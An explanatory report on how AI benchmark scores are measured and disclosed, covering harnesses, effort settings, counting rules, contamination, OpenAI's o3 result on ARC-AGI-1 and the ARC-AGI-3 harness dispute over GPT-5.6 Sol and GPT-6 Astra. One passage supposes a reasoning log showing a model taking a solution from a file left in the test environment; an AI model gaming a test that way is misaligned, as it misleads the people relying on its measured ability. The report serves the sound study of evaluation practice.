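# Disclosure of AI benchmark results: per-problem results, reasoning logs and competitor comparisons

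## What a benchmark score is and how it gets published

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to measure what a model can do. The problems may be mathematics questions, bugs to fix in real software or puzzles on coloured grids, and the score is usually the share of them that the model solves. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish a handful of these scores when they announce a new model, often in a chart that gives one number each for the new model, older models and competitors' models.

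The people who run a benchmark choose which version of the model to test, what software to put around it, how many tries to allow and how to mark the answers. Most scores are published without some of these details. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), consistent practices for making such results transparent and repeatable are only beginning to emerge.

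### From the run to the chart

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a benchmark of 100 problems and the model solves 76. The launch-day chart will show 76%. The developer makes many decisions before arriving at that figure.

The developer first picks which version of the model to test. It usually has several, such as snapshots from different stages of training, larger and smaller variants, and variants with and without the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The version that scored 76 may not be the one customers get. OpenAI states in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that it ran two cybersecurity benchmarks on the model without the safeguards it uses in production. Testing this way is sensible for finding out the worst a model could do, but the scores are a poor guide to what subscribers will see.

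The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. It builds the prompt, provides tools such as a code interpreter, carries notes from one step to the next, and controls when to retry or stop. A score depends on both the model and the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another harness on the same software-engineering benchmark.

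Then the developer sets the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Suppose the invented model solves 61 problems at low effort, 70 at medium and 76 at high. All three scores are accurate, but the chart has room for only one. Higher effort costs more and takes longer, so the best score may come from a setting that few customers use. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a score for GPT-6 Astra at "max" effort but lists the model's default as medium.

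Engineers also adjust the prompt, tools and settings to get the best performance they can from the model. This is called elicitation, and it is legitimate, since a badly worded prompt can hide an ability the model has. But tuning on the same problems that supply the score can inflate it. If the developer's engineers rewrote the prompt eleven times while watching the result on these 100 problems, part of the 76 reflects how well the prompt fits those problems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The network, which includes nine countries and the European Union, suggests as a starting point that evaluators tune on 70 to 80% of the problems and report only on the rest. On a 100-problem benchmark, that leaves 20 to 30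 problems for the final score, so each is worth between three and five points.

Grading is often mechanical, with a program comparing the model's answer with the stored one. Where an answer has no single correct form, such as an essay or a research plan, developers commonly have another language model mark it against a written rubric. The International Network asks evaluators to check such a model's marking against that of humans on a sample. Even mechanical grading involves choices. Suppose three of the invented model's 24 failures happened because the connection timed out before an answer came back. The score is 76 of 100 if the developer counts them as wrong, but 76 of 97, or 78.4%, if it drops them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks unfinished tasks as incorrect.

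Averaging comes next, and every evaluation harness supports it in some form, according to *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of such software. It matters most when the developer allows several attempts at each problem. Suppose the invented model gets three attempts at each, and that it solves 62 problems every time, 18 twice, 6 once and 14 never. The same 300 attempts then support four different scores:

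| Rule for counting a problem as solved | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct on all three attempts | 62% |
| Mean over all attempts | 76% |
| Correct on at least two of three | 80% |
| Correct on at least one of three ("pass@3") | 86% |

None of these rules is wrong. The first suits a buyer who needs reliability, and the last is reasonable if someone can easily check the answers and keep the good one. But a chart that shows 86% without the rule, beside a rival's 80% under a different rule, gives very little evidence of which model is better. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, a page on one of the benchmarks described below, states that AI systems get two attempts per problem. Chance also affects scores. With 100 problems and a score of 76%, the standard error is about four points (the square root of 0.76 × 0.24 / 100), so a lead of two or three points on such a benchmark could easily be luck.

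The last step is choosing which scores to publish. A developer that ran five benchmarks at three effort levels in two harnesses has thirty scores, and its chart will show perhaps five. If it publishes the highest of the six scores on each benchmark, each published score will tend to be a little higher than a new run would give, even if nobody cheated, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. A tester can guard against this by showing all the settings it tried. ARC Prize's policy is to test a model at several reasoning levels, and it commits to naming any level it leaves out and explaining why.

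Developers publish the results they select in two kinds of document, launch posts and system cards. A launch post is a web page that announces the model to customers and the press, with charts, short claims and whatever test conditions fit into the footnotes. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, against 65.7% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the sentence ends with a footnote mark. A system card is a longer technical document that mainly describes the model, its safety tests and its known risks, and often explains how the developer ran its tests. The 76% may appear in either document, or in both with different amounts of explanation, so a reader who wants the test conditions generally has to look beyond the chart.

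### The ARC-AGI benchmarks

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a useful example because its maker documents its testing at length and developers often quote it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet founded in 2024, runs all three versions of the benchmark. It tests models, keeps the leaderboard and holds competitions for outside teams.

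Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the format but requires longer chains of reasoning, with several rules that interact or symbols that change meaning with context. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

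ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and even the goal by acting. The score measures how few actions the player needs. For each level, the scorer divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. A model that finished every level with about 1.4 times the baseline number of actions would score 50%, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model finished half the games.

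### Why some problems stay hidden

A benchmark measures a model's ability only if the model has not seen the problems before. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a benchmark's problems or answers before the test. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. Benchmark makers respond by splitting their problems into sets with different degrees of secrecy. ARC Prize has used four such sets, and its *ARC-AGI-1* page, the companion page for ARC-AGI-2 and the ARC-AGI-3 paper give their sizes.

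| Problem set | Who can see it | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | Anyone; developers may train on it | 400 | 1,000 | none |
| Public evaluation | Anyone; for testing models that have not seen it | 400 | 120 | 25 (demonstration only) |
| Semi-private | The tester, and outside companies whose models receive it during a test | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Private | The tester and a very few trusted partners | 100 | 120 | 55 |

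The semi-private set exists because ARC Prize cannot run most commercial models on its own machines. It has to send each problem to the developer's servers, where the problem could end up in a log or a later training run. ARC Prize asks the providers it tests to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It uses the private set for competitions, in which teams hand over their programs, so those problems never have to be sent to a developer's servers.

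Testing on hidden problems can reveal that a system suits a benchmark's public problems better than new ones. In 2024 ARC Prize tested several older systems on public and semi-private problems from ARC-AGI-1 and published both scores for each in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The program that won the first ARC competition in 2020 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations fell from 39% on the public problems to 17% on the semi-private ones. The language model Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14%, while an entry by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt went from 42% to 43%. The public problems were easier, which explains part of the drops, so ARC Prize now treats scores on the two sets as consistent if they are within ten points of each other on this benchmark. The 2020 program's gap was 22 points, and the excess is most likely because its operations suited the public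 problems better than new ones.

Even without seeing a benchmark's hidden problems, a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or by design. Its evidence is a passage in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's own numbering of colours although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. This shows that the model had learned from ARC material, but not that any hidden problem leaked. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately made its hidden games unlike the public ones, which should help. However, ARC Prize's April 2026 paper says the hidden games are harder, while its current testing policy says the public ones are. Until it is clear which are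 harder, a gap between a model's public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to interpret.

Another defence is to write problems that are newer than the model's knowledge. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have been exposed to old software vulnerabilities, so it built a version of one cybersecurity benchmark labelled June–August 2026. Artificial Analysis dates the model's knowledge to April 2026.

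### Who measures and who relies on the result

A self-reported result is a score that the model's developer measured and published. A third-party result comes from another organization. A score is self-reported even if someone else wrote the benchmark, so when the invented developer runs somebody else's 100 problems itself, the 76% is self-reported. The two kinds of score often differ even when everyone is honest because, as ARC Prize points out, testers differ in which problems they include and how they prompt the model.

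Many people act on benchmark scores without having seen the tests run. Companies use them to choose which model to buy or build on, and NIST names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Investors see them too, and ARC Prize lists early-stage fundraising among the reasons organisations publicise their ARC-AGI scores. Researchers use scores to track progress and show that a new method beats an old one. Governments use them as evidence about risk. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several of its main provisions.

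These readers do not all need the same figure. A customer mostly wants to know how well the model performs at the price and settings on offer, while a regulator worried about misuse wants to know the best performance a determined team could get from it. A single score can serve at most one of them, and neither can tell which unless the test conditions are reported too.

A developer that reports a score of 76% could also publish per-problem results, which list the problems the model solved and on which attempts. Outsiders could then recount the score under another rule or find out whether all the failures are of one type. The developer could also publish reasoning logs, which record the model's thinking on the way to an answer. A log could show whether the model worked a problem out or found the solution in a file left in the test environment. Competitor comparisons raise a separate problem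 because the competitor's score depends on its own harness, effort setting and counting rule, and the developer publishing the comparison may have chosen all three.

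## OpenAI's o3 result on ARC-AGI and what its report left out

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where its GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize ran the tests and published a report by Chollet the same day. The report disclosed more than most launch-day material, including token counts, running times and costs. But it lacked a measurement that Chollet soon agreed would have been valuable, and people spent the following days arguing over what the score meant.

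### The scores before o3

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that OpenAI trained it to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Its predecessor, o1, worked the same way. A preview of o1 scored 18% on the semi-private tasks in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), under the same plain prompt as other companies' models. ARC Prize warned at the time that a single score is no longer objective once a model can spend a variable amount of computing on each answer, because accuracy rises with the budget.

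Small outside teams were well ahead of the commercial models by then. On the public leaderboard that ARC Prize published in December 2024, Jeremy Berman came first with 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, a joint entry that included a group at MIT scored 47.5%, and Ryan Greenblatt scored 43%. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's examples.

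The MIT group used test-time training, which adjusts a model slightly for each puzzle before it answers. The program hides one of the puzzle's worked examples to use as a practice question, and makes more by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. It trains a small add-on to the model on these, answers the real question, and starts afresh on the next puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method scored 53.0% on the public evaluation tasks with a small language model, and 61.9% when combined with programs that search for a rule in code. The 47.5% is the semi-private score of a joint entry that the group built with another team, as ARC Prize explained in *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published on 18 December, two days before OpenAI announced o3.

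ARC Prize also held a competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, with $600,000 for the first team to reach 85% on the private tasks. Programs had to run on the competition's machines within 12 hours and without internet access. According to ARC Prize, the ARChitects won first prize in 2024 with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but could not win because it did not publish its code. The 87.5% that o3 scored was above the 85% threshold, but o3 did not win the $600,000 because OpenAI could not have entered it without handing over the model.

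### What ARC Prize reported in December

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) covers o3's results on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI chose two settings, a cheaper one in which o3 produced 6 samples per task and a more expensive one in which it produced 1,024. Each sample is an independent attempt at the puzzle from the same prompt.

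| Problem set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Cost per task, as now listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The scores are not whole numbers because some tasks have more than one test grid, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) points out in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. The high-compute setting used about 172 times as much computing as the low-compute setting and scored 11.8 points higher on the semi-private tasks. In both settings, the gap between public and semi-private scores is within the ten-point margin that ARC Prize treats as consistent, so the table gives no sign that o3 was overfitted to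 the public evaluation tasks.

The report does not state how o3 turned 1,024 samples into an answer, although the rule for combining samples can change a score substantially. Both Mitchell and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) took it to be a majority vote. The token counts on the semi-private tasks fit that reading. They work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, as if the large run were the small run repeated some 170 times. On the public tasks, the small run used about 46,000 tokens per sample and the large run about 23,000, and ARC Prize gives no reason for the difference. Chollet speculated in the report that o3 searched through possible chains of thought with a second model judging them, while Interconnects saw no evidence of this. Neither could settle the question because OpenAI had not described the method.

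The costs are less certain than the scores because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to assume one. In December 2024 it used the price of o1, about $60 per million tokens. This put the small run on the public tasks at $6,677, as Willison (2024) noted at the time in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. ARC Prize gave no cost for the large runs then, but by January its *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) included one for the large run. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive product, on 24 March 2025, and to that of o3-pro on 10 December 2025. The table below applies each price to the same token counts for the semi-private tasks.

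| When | Price assumed, per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | $60 (o1) | $20 | $3,400 |
| From March 2025 | about $600 (o1-pro) | $200 | about $34,000 |
| From December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

*OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported the March revision as a rise from about $3,000 to nearer $30,000 per task, with "less impressive results". Neither the scores nor the amount of computing had changed. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gave the revised price for the small run ($200) but the original price for the large one ($3,400). ARC Prize's own table makes a similar mistake. Its figure of $167 per task for the small public run only makes sense at the March price, and would be about $22 at the current price.

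Whether o3 qualified for the leaderboard also depended on the assumed price. Under the rule Interconnects quotes, entries could spend at most $10,000 on the 500 public and semi-private tasks combined. The two small runs used 144.5 million tokens in total, which would cost about $8,700 at the first price, $87,000 at the second and $11,600 at the third, so o3 qualified only at the first. ARC Prize still describes the 75.7% as within budget and first on the leaderboard. All three prices are borrowed from other products, so tokens, which ARC Prize measured, are a better basis for comparison.

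### What "tuned" meant

ARC Prize labeled both o3 points on its graph "tuned." In a short note in its report, it explained that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training set and had shared no further details. The organization also said it had not yet tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from ARC data.

The public training set has 400 tasks, so 75% is 300 tasks, the number Mitchell also gives. But the April 2025 follow-up, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), reports OpenAI's statement that training included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Read literally, that could be 750 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks. At least 350 of those would have to be evaluation tasks, even if OpenAI had used every training task, and the public scores of 82.8% and 91.5% would then mean very little. The December wording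 is more specific and is probably correct, and the later phrase is probably loose shorthand for it. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by stating the number of tasks and the name of the set.

OpenAI also did not explain how it trained o3 on the puzzles. It might have included them, with their answers, in a much larger body of training text, or it might have trained o3 to solve them over repeated attempts, with a reward for each correct solution. o3 could have learned much more from the same 300 puzzles with the second method.

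### Gary Marcus's objections and the replies

Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected the complaints in *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*. He accepted that ARC-AGI was a good addition to the available benchmarks and that the test had followed its rules, but he objected to the impression the announcement gave.

He complained that an ordinary viewer of the launch video would think o3 had taken the test without preparation, seeing only a few worked examples per puzzle, as a person does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added to the confusion by suggesting in the video that the company had not targeted the test. Viewers who later tried to transcribe the remark disagreed about what he said because part of it is inaudible.

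Chollet replied that the public training set exists to be trained on. He was right about the rules, as Marcus had conceded, but his reply didn't address the complaint about what the video told people. OpenAI staff wrote that o3 was a general model, that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of its training data, and that the company had done no extra ARC-specific tuning on the final version. Their account may well be accurate, but outsiders couldn't check it, and even a tiny fraction of the training data can have a large effect on a test with such an unusual format.

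The MIT experiments give some idea of how large the effect of training on ARC-style puzzles can be. On 80 of the public tasks, Akyürek and colleagues report that a baseline with no such training solved none, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic ARC-style puzzles solved 36% before any test-time training. These were small models that saw far more ARC-like material than 300 puzzles, and o1 had scored 18% and higher without any ARC training that OpenAI disclosed, so o3 without ARC training probably would not have scored near zero. But the experiments make it hard to assume that the training had a negligible effect on o3's score.

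The most serious of Marcus's points is the missing baseline. Adan Becerra, a scientist he cites, argued that OpenAI should ideally have published the model's score without the ARC training, and Chollet publicly agreed. Readers could then have seen how much of o3's gain came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on the test's format. OpenAI may have had a practical reason for omitting that score. If the puzzles were mixed into a much larger body of training data, there was no o3 without ARC training to test, and making one would have meant repeating a very expensive training run. In that case, the honest course was to say in the video that no such comparison existed. If a version from before the ARC training did exist, testing it with 6 samples on the semi-private tasks would have cost about $2,000 at the December price.

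Marcus also objected that without the baseline nobody could compare o3 with people, who need no practice set. The available human figures do not help much. Mitchell cites an earlier estimate of about 85% for average people, based on parts of the easier training set. Akyürek and colleagues describe their own score of 61.9% on the public evaluation tasks as matching average human performance. Chollet's claim in the report that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on ARC-AGI therefore depends a good deal on which tasks the people attempted.

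### The results missing from the graphs

The remaining objection was about the charts. Marcus, crediting a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that OpenAI's and ARC Prize's graphs both left out the MIT work and other results between o1 and o3, which made the advance over the whole field look much bigger than it was. ARC Prize's graph seems to have included one outside entry, since people discussing it that week mentioned that the best Kaggle score was above o1's. A fuller comparison would add the stronger systems from the public leaderboard. All the scores below are for the same 100 semi-private tasks.

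| System | Score | Lead of o3 with 6 samples (75.7%) | Lead of o3 with 1,024 samples (87.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 70.7 points | 82.5 points |
| o1-preview | 18% | 57.7 | 69.5 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 40.7 | 52.5 |
| Greenblatt | 43% | 32.7 | 44.5 |
| Joint entry with the MIT group | 47.5% | 28.2 | 40.0 |
| Berman | 53.6% | 22.1 | 33.9 |

The o1 figure comes from ARC Prize's January 2025 table. On the day of the announcement, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop posted a list, recorded by Interconnects, that gives 32% for o1 at high effort and about 50% for o1 pro. The list mixes problem sets, since its 21% for o1-preview matches the model's score on the public set, not its semi-private score of 18%.

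With 6 samples, o3 scored about 41 points higher than o1 and 22 points higher than the best previous system on the public leaderboard. A reader who saw only OpenAI's models would have thought o3's lead over the field was nearly twice as large as it was. Marcus placed the MIT work halfway between o1 and o3, which is about right if he meant o1-preview and the 6-sample run. If the starting point is o1 at high effort, the joint MIT entry is roughly a third of the way to o3.

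Even 22 points is a big lead, and luck alone is a poor explanation for it. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between 75.7% and 53.6% is about 6.6 points if the two results are treated as independent. Chollet had grounds for calling the result a breakthrough. He was less fair to the field when he opened his report by recalling that ARC-AGI-1 scores had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, because a reader could easily conclude that nobody had got past 5%.

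OpenAI trained o3 on 300 of the puzzles. In that respect, the systems that Berman, Greenblatt and the MIT group built specially for these puzzles are a closer match for the tuned o3 than o1 is. It is normal to chart only one company's models, and there is some reason to separate a general product from specially built systems, but this defense of the charts works only if o3 had not also been prepared for the test.

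None of the leads in the table is a clean measurement, though, because the systems spent very different amounts. By ARC Prize's January figures, o1 at high effort cost $1.31 per task, while o3 cost $20 with 6 samples and $3,400 with 1,024. Outside entries had to stay within the $10,000 limit, so the o3 score to compare with Berman's is 75.7%, and even that run stayed within the limit only at the first of the three prices. ARC Prize also notes that the commercial models on that leaderboard, including o1-preview, had a single attempt per task.

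Comparing scores from different problem sets can shrink o3's apparent lead, just as the charts enlarged it. o3's 75.7% on the semi-private tasks is only 13.8 points above the MIT group's 61.9% on the public tasks. On the public tasks alone, o3 with 6 samples scored 82.8% and the joint entry 62.8%, a lead of 20 points. The ARChitects' 53.5% is from the private tasks, and its closeness to Berman's 53.6% is a coincidence.

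Late in its report, ARC Prize says that a large ensemble of the Kaggle programs, each using little compute, could score 81% on the private tasks. That falls between o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5%, but o3 was tested on different problems. ARC Prize does not describe there how it combined the programs. If it chose or weighted them after seeing which did well, 81% overstates how well the ensemble would do on new problems. Still, the score suggests that specialised methods could solve much of the benchmark before o3 arrived, and Chollet concluded that ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturated.

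### The o3 that the public received

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested earlier, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. In ARC Prize's April tests, the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and the other seven counted as wrong. On ARC-AGI-2, which had come out in March, it scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium.

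In December, ARC Prize guessed that o3 might score under 30% on the new benchmark even at high compute. By March, according to Data Phoenix, o3 was expected to score no more than 20% at the large setting.

At high effort, the released o3 answered 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. It failed to respond or timed out on the rest. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back early were more often correct, and the missing tasks were ones that weaker settings also tended to fail. ARC Prize was right to leave it out, and it published the partial numbers along with its reason. Counting the missing tasks as wrong would put the score at about 30%, but a chart showing the 82% without the number of tasks answered would make the product look nearly as strong as the December demonstration.

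The released o3 is not a clean substitute for the missing untrained baseline, because it differed from o3-preview in more than its training on ARC-AGI. OpenAI did not train it directly on the benchmark, although ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely because the puzzles are public. It scored 53%, 22.7 points below o3-preview's 75.7%. But the released model also handled images as well as text, OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power available per answer. Any of these differences could account for part of the drop. The April test still shows that a version of o3 with no direct ARC training beat o1's 35% by a wide margin, so practice on 300 puzzles does not fully explain the December result.

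The 87.5% score on ARC-AGI that customers heard about in December came from a system that OpenAI never sold. The o3 model they could buy in April scored 53%.

### What was published and what was missing

OpenAI and ARC Prize made the following public:

- scores on both the semi-private and the public evaluation tasks, at two settings;
- the number of samples per task, the tokens used, and the time per task for the semi-private runs;
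- estimated costs, with dated notes on the later changes;
- the fact that OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public training set;
- results, attempts and the prompt from the high-compute test, which ARC Prize released so that others could study the puzzles o3 failed;
- in April, confirmation that the released o3 was a different model.

The following were missing:

- a score for o3 without the ARC training, or a statement that no such version existed;
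- an account of how the ARC puzzles entered the training, and one consistent description of how many there were;
- the rule that turned 6 or 1,024 samples into one answer;
- o3's reasoning, which was not among the data that ARC Prize released;
- a real price, so that every cost was an estimate;
- the leading outside systems, at 43% to 53.6% on the same tasks, in the graphs that most people saw;
- a clear explanation of the training on the launch video itself.

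## The conditions of a test run

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 13.3% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's official harness. It scored 38.3% on the same games after OpenAI changed two settings, and 100% in a harness that outside researchers had built for ARC-AGI-3. Scores depend on the test conditions as well as the model, just as o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5% came from runs on two different budgets. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed in the summer of 2026 about which conditions were right.

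### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 counts only a player's moves, not thinking or tool calls. A move is a key press, an undo or a click on one cell of a 64-by-64 grid. For each level, the scorer compares the model's move count with the human baseline and squares the ratio.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked the finishers by number of moves and took the upper median, the third-best when four or five people finished. A level's score can't go above 115%, which keeps one lucky shortcut from having too much effect on the game's score.

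The level scores go into a weighted average in which later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. A game's score also can't exceed the weight of the levels the model completed. The scorer then averages over all the games. Some invented examples show the effect of these rules:

| Play in a five-level game | Game score |
|---|---|
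| All five levels in the baseline number of moves | 100% |
| First four levels in half the baseline number, fifth unfinished | 66.7% |
| All five levels in twice the baseline number | 25% |

OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on this scale, not 100%. Testers lost a lot of credit for slow play, gained at most 15% for fast play, and got nothing for the remaining levels if they gave up. When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one.

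Anyone recomputing the scores has to know whether the 1.15 cap applies before or after squaring. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies it before, which would allow a level to score 132%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another harness, gives the official scorer's formula, which applies the cap after squaring. This agrees with the 115% limit in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's own text. The difference matters mainly for high scores. For example, a model that plays the first four of five levels in half the baseline number of moves and the last in 1.25 times the baseline scores 98% with the cap after squaring and 100% with the cap before.

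To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. Finishing the level that slowly would earn at most 4%, so its paper calls the effect on scores negligible. But a model has to finish each level to reach the next, so if the cut-off ends the game, the model also loses any score it could have earned on later levels.

### What the official harness discarded

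The official harness gave the model no tools and a very short prompt, which said that the model was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

A reasoning model works through a problem in private reasoning, which the customer usually can't see, before it writes a visible reply. The harness kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning after every move. Suppose a model spends several thousand words working out that a red block opens a gate, then replies with the single word for "move left". On the next turn, its record shows the move but not the reason for it.

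The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame of a game is a grid of 4,096 cells, so the conversation held at most about 42 frames, even at one character per cell. In a long game, the model no longer had access to the early moves in which it had tried out the controls.

OpenAI described this on 29 July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had been puzzled that Sol, which had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's earlier analysis of GPT-5.5 replays prompted OpenAI's engineers to look at Sol's attempts. They then reran the public games with two settings that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex.

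The first was retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Sol no longer had to work out the game from scratch on every turn, so it spent less time thinking before each move. The second was compaction, which replaces the history with a summary when the conversation grows too long. The official harness deletes the oldest part instead.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

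OpenAI reported this result itself, on public games. It published a score only for the two settings together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also measured its window in tokens instead of characters, although it says the two are nearly equivalent because most of the text is grids. It doesn't say in the post how many times it ran each configuration. Even so, a gain of 25 points is hard to attribute to luck, and ARC Prize found an even bigger effect on a newer model in its own tests in September.

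### ARC Prize's reply

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* records the answer. ARC Prize said that its official scores used a standard approach, without settings specific to one provider, so that comparisons would be fair. Chollet went further and separated two kinds of harness. Those that someone built to solve the benchmark, or that contain knowledge of its format, are off limits. General API settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3, and that every customer can use, are allowed. (An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model.)

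This rule allowed OpenAI's two settings, so Chollet had in effect conceded that the 7.8% result put Sol at a disadvantage. He said ARC Prize and OpenAI had already discussed compaction at length. He also acknowledged that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

These numbers do not support The Decoder's headline claim that Sol had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. The effort settings may also differ. OpenAI ran Sol at maximum effort, but according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a short testing window left time to test Opus 5 only at high effort.

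### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games in two setups, running all six effort levels in each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the shared minimal one, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction.

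| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

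With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Effort made almost no difference to its score with the adapter but a very large difference in the Standard harness, where more effort did not always raise the score. Astra scored twice as high there with no reasoning as with low effort.

ARC Prize doesn't explain that reversal. A model with its private reasoning switched off may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. At low effort, that reasoning would go into the private channel, where the harness would delete it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and chance may also have played a part because each figure in the table comes from a single run.

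The adapter also cost less at every effort level. ARC Prize reports that it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 pairings of a game with an effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. These are about a third of the 480 possible pairings across the public and semi-private games. The comparison excludes games that the Standard harness failed to solve, so it doesn't measure the time and tokens wasted on them.

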